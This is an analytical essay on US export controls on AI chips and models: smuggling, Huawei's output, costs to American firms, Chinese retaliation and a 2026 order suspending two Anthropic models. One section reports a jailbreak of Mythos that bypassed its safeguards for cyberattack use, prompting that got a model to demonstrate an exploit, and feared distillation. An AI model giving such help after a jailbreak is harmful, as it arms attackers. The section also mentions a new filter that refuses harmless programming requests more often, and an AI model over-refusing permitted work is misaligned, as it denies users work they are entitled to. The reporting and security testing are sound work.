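A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December 2026. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) expected the House to vote on it that week. The chip restrictions were close to passing but not yet law.

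BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the Overwatch Act would mainly prevent the administration from trading that ban away, as it did with the restriction on the H200. The Chip Security Act would add a way to find out where a chip is after it is sold, which the existing rules lack.

An official can judge these or any other denial controls by asking whether there is a chokepoint, whether the target can buy elsewhere, how much of the item gets through anyway, how quickly the target can make a substitute, and whether going without the item would limit what the target wants to do.

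### Is there a chokepoint, and can China buy elsewhere?

The most powerful chips do have a chokepoint, and it is tightest in memory. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI finds that a shortage of HBM is the main limit on the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

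Many of the chips Huawei has sold as a domestic alternative contain foreign-made parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Of these, about 430,000 would use memory left in the stockpile or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 would use other smuggled memory. About a third of the year's production would therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei could not readily buy today.

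Huawei has also designed its chips to work around the shortage of HBM. When a model answers a question, the chips first process the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generate the answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. Huawei intends one version of its new Ascend 950 for prompt processing, and that version uses slower memory that Chinese firms can supply in quantity. It saves its HBM for another version that handles generation.

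Wolf's condition for an effective unilateral control is that the item is not widely available. This still holds at the top of the market, where China has no foreign supplier outside the controls that could replace Nvidia. It holds less well for chips used to run finished models. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. A customer whose work depends mostly on memory speed might therefore lose little by buying Huawei's chip, although Nvidia's better software would still be a reason to choose the B300.

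### How much leaks?

Smugglers get around chip controls by diverting hardware to China, and Chinese customers get around them by remotely renting computing power from hardware that stays abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

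Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If that is right, smuggling has given China about 50% more compute than it would otherwise have. Trade records support the finding that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

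Estimates vary widely because smuggled sales go unreported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless the US government requires sellers to know their customers, it cannot tell how China uses its compute or how Chinese buyers get around the rules. This makes it hard to tell whether a control is failing or just working imperfectly.

Chips that Chinese developers rent remotely are even harder to count. Estimates of the chips inside China, or of the chips Chinese developers own, leave out those they rent in Malaysia or Singapore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. American prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, which the company denies.

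The November rule should make large rentals riskier, but it depends on what a seller knows about its customers' customers and on an agency, BIS, that may not have wanted it. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Companies can help with enforcement if they have a reason to. Days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

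How much leakage would defeat a chip control depends on the control's aim. Chinese developers would need hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips to close much of the gap with their American competitors. An army that wanted a few thousand for a weapons programme could get them from a leak one-hundredth the size of Epoch AI's median estimate. The chip controls may therefore slow China's AI industry while doing little to keep chips from the Chinese military, even though officials often defend them on military grounds.

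### How fast can China make its own?

In August 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Epoch AI's estimates from a year later do not support his claim.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
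| Average compute per chip in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei will nearly double its annual chip output but still produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. At the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 percent. These figures compare the chips' rated performance, and the real gap is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature.

Huawei is unlikely to catch up soon. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures its logic dies, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In mass production, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC can fit 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage until at least 2030. Huawei can compensate with larger dies and more dies in each package, but a single defect then ruins more silicon.

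The memory constraint should ease sooner. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. But Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in compute per gigabyte should grow from 3 times to 9 times over the same period. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 percent.

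In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic so that it can use less advanced machines. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked design.

Huawei does better with whole systems than with individual chips. It connects 384 of its chips into one unit, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, which partly makes up for each chip's weaker performance. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but more than enough for serious model development, given that DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips weaker than H100s.

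Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and that developers have begun training on them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Developers may still prefer Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips buggy, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them and accept higher costs when they cannot.

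China can therefore make a usable substitute now, but not in the quantity or quality its developers would buy on an open market. Epoch AI does not expect that to change before 2030.

### Do chips limit what Chinese developers want to do?

A control can restrict a scarce item successfully and still fail if the target can reach its goal without much of it. The compute gap is clear. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, a share that was falling, but this excludes smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises the share to about 9 percent, so smuggling may explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

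According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The United States has about seven times as much as China. If American compute grew at the world rate, China now has as much as the United States had roughly 20 months earlier.

The models are much closer than that. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. A model from Z.ai led the world ranking for coding by AI agents that month. In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

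A single release can move these percentages considerably, as the fall from 9 to 6 percent in one month shows. Benchmarks also compress differences between high-scoring models, because a model that already gets most answers right has little room to improve. The comparison covers only public models, and developers on both sides may have stronger ones in-house.

Defenders of the controls can point to what Chinese developers have said. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Chinese technology leaders played down the idea that they were about to overtake the United States. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) presented this as the industry coming to terms with its shortage of compute. Developers have some motive to exaggerate a shortage, because it excuses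 a weaker model and may attract state support. But they also pay to smuggle and rent restricted chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough.

On this view, the models score similarly because benchmarks measure how well one model answers one question, which is what compute limits least. Compute also determines how many users a company can serve, how many agents it can run at once and how many experiments its researchers can try. A country with a seventh as much compute could match a rival's best model a few months later but be unable to run its own on the same scale. That difference in scale should matter more as agents take over more work, including AI research.

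Critics reply that scarcity has led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence finds that American companies use plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach and may give up some performance for it. If a control makes the target more efficient, the target can do more with each chip it smuggles in or makes itself. Critics add that guaranteed demand from Chinese customers gives Huawei and its suppliers money to improve, which they would struggle to earn if they had to compete with Nvidia.

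The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them to far larger stocks of chips. An improvement that both sides adopt does not by itself narrow the gap. It does help the side with less compute reach a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can help build a weapon. Chip controls can delay China from reaching that level, but greater efficiency lets it get there sooner.

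The argument about China's domestic industry is stronger, but it concerns the 2030s more than the present. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive in the next few years, a control that slows China now but strengthens its chip industry later could still benefit Washington. If they arrive after 2030, the same control may have helped to create a rival supplier that the United States can't control. The two camps often disagree about when these systems will arrive, but don't state that disagreement.

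### What Beijing's response to the H200 reveals

The H200 policy gave Chinese companies a legal way to ease their shortage, but Beijing discouraged them from using it. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

The offer was potentially large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so three million of them equal three million H100-equivalents in processing power. That is more than three times Huawei's expected output in 2026, and it would have more than doubled the stock of about two million that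 Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the whole country.

Beijing's reluctance suggests that it values a domestic industry enough to give up compute for it. Each H200 a Chinese company buys is an order Huawei loses. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last, since Washington had cut off the H20 in April 2025 and restored it within months. A company that built its plans around the H200 could lose its supply the next time the policy changed. Wolf predicted this reaction, and it persisted after Washington relaxed the control.

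Beijing's rejection of American chips does not show that Chinese developers have enough of them. A government that wants independence in ten years can refuse chips that a company wants for a model it plans to release in six months, and the smuggling figures suggest that many companies would have bought more. Nor does the rejection show that the controls failed, because while it lasts, China has the shortage that the controls were supposed to cause. The United States loses the sales whichever government blocks them.

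The episode is discouraging for a government that hopes to trade a control for concessions. Washington offered something it thought China wanted badly, but China's leaders valued it less than Washington expected. They might value access to chipmaking machines or HBM more, since those would help Chinese industry instead of competing with it.

### The comparison nobody can make

China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the controls reduced its share, because nobody knows what the share would be without them. If China would have had 25 percent in an open market, the controls removed 15 percentage points. If it would have had only 12 percent, they removed 2, and the United States accepted all their drawbacks for very little benefit.

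Some of the gap would probably exist without the controls, because companies with less revenue buy fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But a shortage of chips also reduces revenue, because developers need chips to serve customers. Large Chinese technology companies can also pay for data centres with money from their other businesses, as Alibaba plans to do. The revenue figures therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the controls and how much is due to a smaller market.

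Comparing China before and after October 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls. China had been supporting its chip industry for years before then, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened without them. Demand for AI also took off just after the controls began, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. American companies then bought chips so fast that China would have fallen behind even if its own supply had grown quickly.

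If the H200 policy had led to large sales, analysts could have watched whether Chinese models improved faster and whether Huawei's orders fell. Beijing prevented this by discouraging purchases, which also complicates the analysis because part of China's shortage since early 2026 has been its own choice.

Chips are scarce in China, and the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are a main reason it cannot soon make enough of its own. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage. The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can build and use than to slow its best models.

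The result is mixed on the second condition for the worst of both worlds. There is some evidence that the controls slow what a government may mainly fear, the large-scale use of Chinese AI in an economy or an army, but much less evidence that they would slow a single dangerous model, if that is its main fear.

### Signs that a control is failing

Because almost any outcome can be made to fit either reading afterwards, a government would do well to choose its warning signs when it adopts a control. For the chip controls, these would be the most informative:

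- **China's share of world compute rises without licensed sales.** The share that Chinese companies owned was still falling at the end of 2025. A sustained rise would mean that smuggling or domestic production was outrunning the controls.
- **Chinese firms supply their own HBM.** If they narrow Nvidia's 73-fold advantage in usable memory to well below 11-fold before 2028, they will have loosened the tightest chokepoint faster than Epoch AI expects.
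- **SMIC passes its present limit.** Large-scale production of chips denser than the 5-nanometre class before 2030 would show that the ban on advanced lithography machines no longer holds SMIC back.
- **The black-market premium disappears.** Buyers in China pay extra for restricted chips only while they are scarce. If smuggled and rented chips cost no more than the same chips do elsewhere, the control is no longer restricting supply.
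- **Developers choose Chinese chips when they could have American ones.** Training on Huawei hardware under pressure shows that China can cope. Choosing it freely, or selling it in quantity to customers in other countries, would show that foreign availability has arrived.
- **Chinese companies match the scale of American services as well as their test scores.** A small benchmark gap is compatible with a control that works. If Chinese developers could also run as many agents for as many customers, compute would no longer be limiting them.

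## Counting the costs to the state that acts alone

A control that keeps chips scarce in China also takes business from the American companies that would have sold them. It is easier to establish whether this is a real cost, the first condition for the worst of both worlds, than whether the control slows anyone, because public companies report their sales and their shares trade daily. Some losses appear within days of an announcement, while others, such as a foreign customer's decision to develop its own supplier, can take a decade to appear and are hard to reverse.

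### Lost sales and research money

BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that American companies may supply only under restrictions. Supplying an organisation on the best-known list, the Entity List, requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched the 732 Chinese organisations on three such lists with data on which companies sell to which. They followed the share prices of 156 American suppliers through 250 listings of their customers between 2010 and 2022. They also compared the suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customer, using data on customers, revenue and jobs for the three years before and after a listing.

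Around the time of a listing, the suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 percent more than expected from market movements. The losses averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened their lending.

Suppliers pulled back further than the law required, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and beginning 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared liability if a customer passed the goods on to a listed company. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not make up the difference with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies adapted better, finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign companies outside the American rules, which at first included ASML.

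The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value. It already includes the profits investors expected the companies to lose in later years, so adding those losses would count them twice. The share-price data end in 2022, just as the AI chip rules began, and most of the listed companies were in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the AI chip rules cost Nvidia, though it does indicate what export controls cost technology suppliers in general.

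Nvidia's accounts show a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025, after Washington restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. The loss was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it. A ban on selling its best chips to Chinese companies costs Nvidia little as long as customers elsewhere want more of them than TSMC can make, because Nvidia can sell those chips to somebody else.

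For a technological race, lost sales matter more if they lead companies to do less research. A company that spends 20 percent of its revenue on research would spend $200 million less if it lost $1 billion in sales and kept the same ratio. However, a CSIS study of about thirty firms found no harm to innovation. That finding is compatible with the results of Crosignani and colleagues, who measured sales, jobs and share prices. They also found no significant cut in capital spending, which suggests that companies protected their long-term plans and saved money elsewhere. Even so, a sample as small as the CSIS study's can easily miss a moderate effect, and new products appear years after the research behind them.

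CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales. It argues that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors, and that a missed sale to Huawei does less damage than a foreign rival filling the order and helping China reach the frontier. By that standard, the New York Fed study's most worrying result is that suppliers not bound by the American rules earned more after a listing.

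The Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also uses the 2014 American restrictions on Russia as a natural experiment, and finds that they made companies less likely to export the targeted goods there. More studies of this kind would help, because a country that can tolerate the cost of controls on a few products may not be able to tolerate the cost of controls on a large share of its exports.

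### When customers design out the supplier

Commercial satellites are the standard warning about the later effects of unilateral controls. In the 1990s, the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Congress responded by moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. Manufacturers then needed the same kind of licence to export a television satellite as to export a weapon, even to an allied country, and the rule also covered many satellite parts.

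European manufacturers took advantage of this. Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without the controlled American parts and marketed them as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Chinese rockets, which could no longer carry American satellites, launched several of them. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put the average American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it.

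How much the rules contributed to that 33-point fall is disputed. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 1999, leaving manufacturers to compete for fewer orders, and European companies had been improving for years with government support. Operators also order only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a single contract can move a country's share by five points. The ITAR-free satellite is better evidence than the market shares, because a customer who pays to avoid American parts is reacting to the rule itself. American officials later found that the satellites contained some controlled parts anyway, and Thales dropped the product.

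In 2013 Congress let the president loosen the rules, and most communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list the next year. The ban on sales to China stayed. It therefore took about 15 years to correct the part of the policy that had hurt sales to allies, and by then European competitors were well established.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes a similar case in machine tools, which the Soviet Union used to make quieter submarine propellers. It says Washington drove American toolmakers out of business by tightening controls in the 1980s. But Japanese manufacturers were already taking their customers, so the controls were probably only partly to blame.

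Customers will find it harder to replace an AI chip than a satellite part, because of the chokepoints in chipmaking and memory. An AI model is much easier to replace, since a company that uses one over the internet can often send the same requests to another after a few days of testing. Controls on models are therefore likely to push customers away faster than controls on chips.

### Retaliation

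The clearest case of retaliation for a chip control came in December 2024. A day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China announced a general ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. China began to require licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump had sharply raised tariffs. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by those on its lists, China announced its broadest controls yet. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long applied the same kind of control to foreign products in the semiconductor trade.

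Beijing suspended the October measures for a year as part of a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi, and Washington suspended its rule on part-owned companies. On 9 November 2026, a day before the Chinese suspension was due to lapse, Beijing extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension runs to 10 January 2027 and also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of controls on the metals it had restricted in 2024, but American military users remain cut off, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

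| Chinese measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2024: general ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 2024: ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| April 2025: case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, needed for high-performance magnets | In force |
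| October 2025: controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China can also reduce supply without an announcement, because officials decide on each licence separately. Capital Economics, a research firm, observed in September 2026 that Chinese rare-earth exports had been falling since the two presidents met in May, although American officials had suggested that China would keep shipments flowing. By October Japan was running short of yttrium, one of the seven elements under licence. The immediate economic effect seemed limited, but the shortage shows that these controls can hurt a country that didn't start the dispute.

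Beijing has mostly threatened retaliation rather than carried it out, so nobody can put a single price on it, but an official can estimate an expected cost. If a full cut-off would cost the economy $50 billion and a new chip control would raise its probability by 10 percentage points, the control has an expected cost of $5 billion. Part of the Chinese response was to tariffs, so not all of it should be attributed to technology controls. The 2025 deal also shows that a state may have to give up a control to escape the retaliation for it.

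Using this leverage has the same drawback for Beijing that chip controls have for Washington, since each interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to finance mines and refineries outside China. But those take years to build, and until they open, an American government that tightens chip controls has to assume that China can interrupt the supply of magnets for American missiles and cars.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

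A government can lose the trust of customers it never meant to restrict. In June 2026, Washington applied export controls to a running AI model for the first time, cutting off allies as well as rivals.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that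 it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order also affected the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff in the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He found the government's legal authority plausible but uncertain, because export law had not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export.

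Washington withdrew its controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A letter the same day exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as it had been before the order. OpenAI faced a milder version of the same policy. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

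#### The security case

The government believed it was dealing with an emergency. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It wanted the model locked down until its security agencies had strengthened their defences, possibly within a few weeks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a report from a single source that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its outputs (distillation).

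Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if its tests are right, foreign availability had already defeated the order for this behaviour, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used a Chinese model instead.

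The case for the order is much stronger if the government feared what Mythos could do without its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a joint British and American test from that July of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next open-weight model. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could obtain. A government that expected such a jailbreak could reasonably have wanted a few weeks to repair its systems before attackers had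 the better tool.

The standoff also led Anthropic to train a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release. It might have agreed to this without a worldwide shutdown, but the administration says a request had already failed.

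#### How much trust did it cost?

Allies reacted within days. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron used the Group of Seven summit in Evian to discuss reaching advanced models through trusted partners. In public, he argued that governments in Europe should not rely on AI that could be cut off from one day to the next. Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026) describes American allies wondering whether Washington saw them as enemies.

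Competitors took advantage of the order. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it marketed as offering access without borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised one as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say all three announcements were responses to the order. The order could plausibly explain the timing and the advertising, but training a model takes much longer than a day, so the developers did not build these models because of it.

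Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when the United States denies access, every foreign customer learns that American AI is a risk. They point to OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the most-used models in 2026. This growth is good evidence that customers have alternatives. But most of it must have come before the order, and low prices would explain it too, so it is weak evidence that the order drove customers to switch. OpenRouter's customers also choose between models more freely than a large company under contract with one developer. CEPA likewise says that European and Asian customers are turning to "less erratic sources", but a fall in American sales abroad would be stronger evidence.

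Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system even though it had been an American ally for decades. By their reasoning, lifting the order after two weeks did little to repair the damage, because customers had learned that Washington could impose another.

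Frontier models are harder to duplicate than GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Most governments therefore can't build models as good as the American ones. But for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can insure itself against a cut-off by running an open-weight model on its own hardware for its most sensitive work. Washington would then lose some business and some of its power to threaten a cut-off, since a country with a working substitute has less to fear from one.

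The hedge has weaknesses. Users can keep the weights they have downloaded, but Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing the next generation. Washington may also restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a cut-off can leave an ally worse defended, because its security teams lose the best tools while attackers still have capable open models and stolen or jailbroken access to closed ones.

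Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, draws on his experience as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry also counts some 135 government-funded national AI projects in 46 countries. Many must have started before the June 2026 order, so the order strengthened a demand for independence that already existed. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a count in which about 70 percent of such projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, so much of the money that governments spend on escaping American control still goes to American companies.

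### Banning a tool at home

A state that restricts AI can also lose the benefits of using it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Neighbouring countries imposed no such restriction, so economists could compare Italian users with similar people elsewhere.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The recovery was partly due to people evading the ban. Searches for tools that get round internet blocks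 rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the harm from the ban look less certain. Using data on more than 36,000 users, it found that less experienced Italian developers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT may have been saving experts time on simple work and slowing beginners down. Programmers now depend on much stronger models, so the 2023 result is not a sound basis for predicting the harm a ban would do today.

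In return, Italy got OpenAI to tell users more about how it used their data, let them object to training on it, and add an age check. Italy is a mid-sized market, and it won these changes in a month without any other state's agreement. But they were easy for OpenAI to make and did not require it to slow down, so Italy was demanding much less than a state that asks a developer to forgo a more capable model.

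A ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States would be a larger test of the same kind. When reports of such a plan appeared in July 2026, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking it to keep existing open models available to American developers. In a separate statement, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of the signatories benefit commercially from open models, but they are right that the ban would restrict law-abiding American companies while leaving foreign attackers free to use the same models.

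### Comparing the costs with the security gained

The simplest comparison is a break-even calculation. Suppose a control costs $130 billion, the total loss in the New York Fed study, and is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The control pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 1.3 percentage points. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the control has to lower the chance by 13 points, which is a large effect for an export rule. The calculation is crude, but to do it an official has to state what the control is expected to prevent and how much it would lower the risk. A net benefit is possible in theory. Crosignani and colleagues cite one model in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors leave the United States better off, despite the losses to its companies.

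Before adopting a restriction, a government could work through these questions:

1. What harm should the control make less likely, and by how many percentage points? A stronger negotiating position or a slower rival counts only for the security it eventually brings.
2. Who will get the sales that domestic companies lose? A domestic buyer waiting for scarce chips makes the cost small, while a foreign competitor that grows on the new business makes it larger every year.
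3. Does the estimate count any loss twice?
4. What does the rival supply that the country cannot replace, and how long would existing stocks last?
5. Which allies and ordinary customers will the rule hit, and can officials exempt them on the first day instead of two weeks later?
6. Could a narrower measure achieve most of the gain? Fixing one safeguard is cheaper than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.
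7. What evidence would lead the government to lift the control, and who will check it on a fixed date?

Accepting these costs is reasonable when the restricted item has no good substitute elsewhere and the restriction is likely to bring a specific security gain before substitutes appear. The ban on Nvidia's best chips currently comes closest to meeting these conditions, since foreign alternatives are far behind and other customers want the chips, which are in short supply. The ban will become harder to justify if the shortage ends or Huawei catches up. Delaying a model with unmatched hacking ability by a few weeks could also be reasonable if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but the delay is wasted if a freely available Chinese model can do what the government fears.

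The harm to a government also depends on the order in which it acts. Retaliation does less damage if the government has stockpiled rare earths before announcing a chip control, and allies lose less trust if officials have consulted them and written their exemptions in advance. Both preparations take months, which an emergency may not allow, but Washington has been restricting chips since 2022 and had time to prepare for most of the measures that followed.

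## Slowing one's own developers without an agreement

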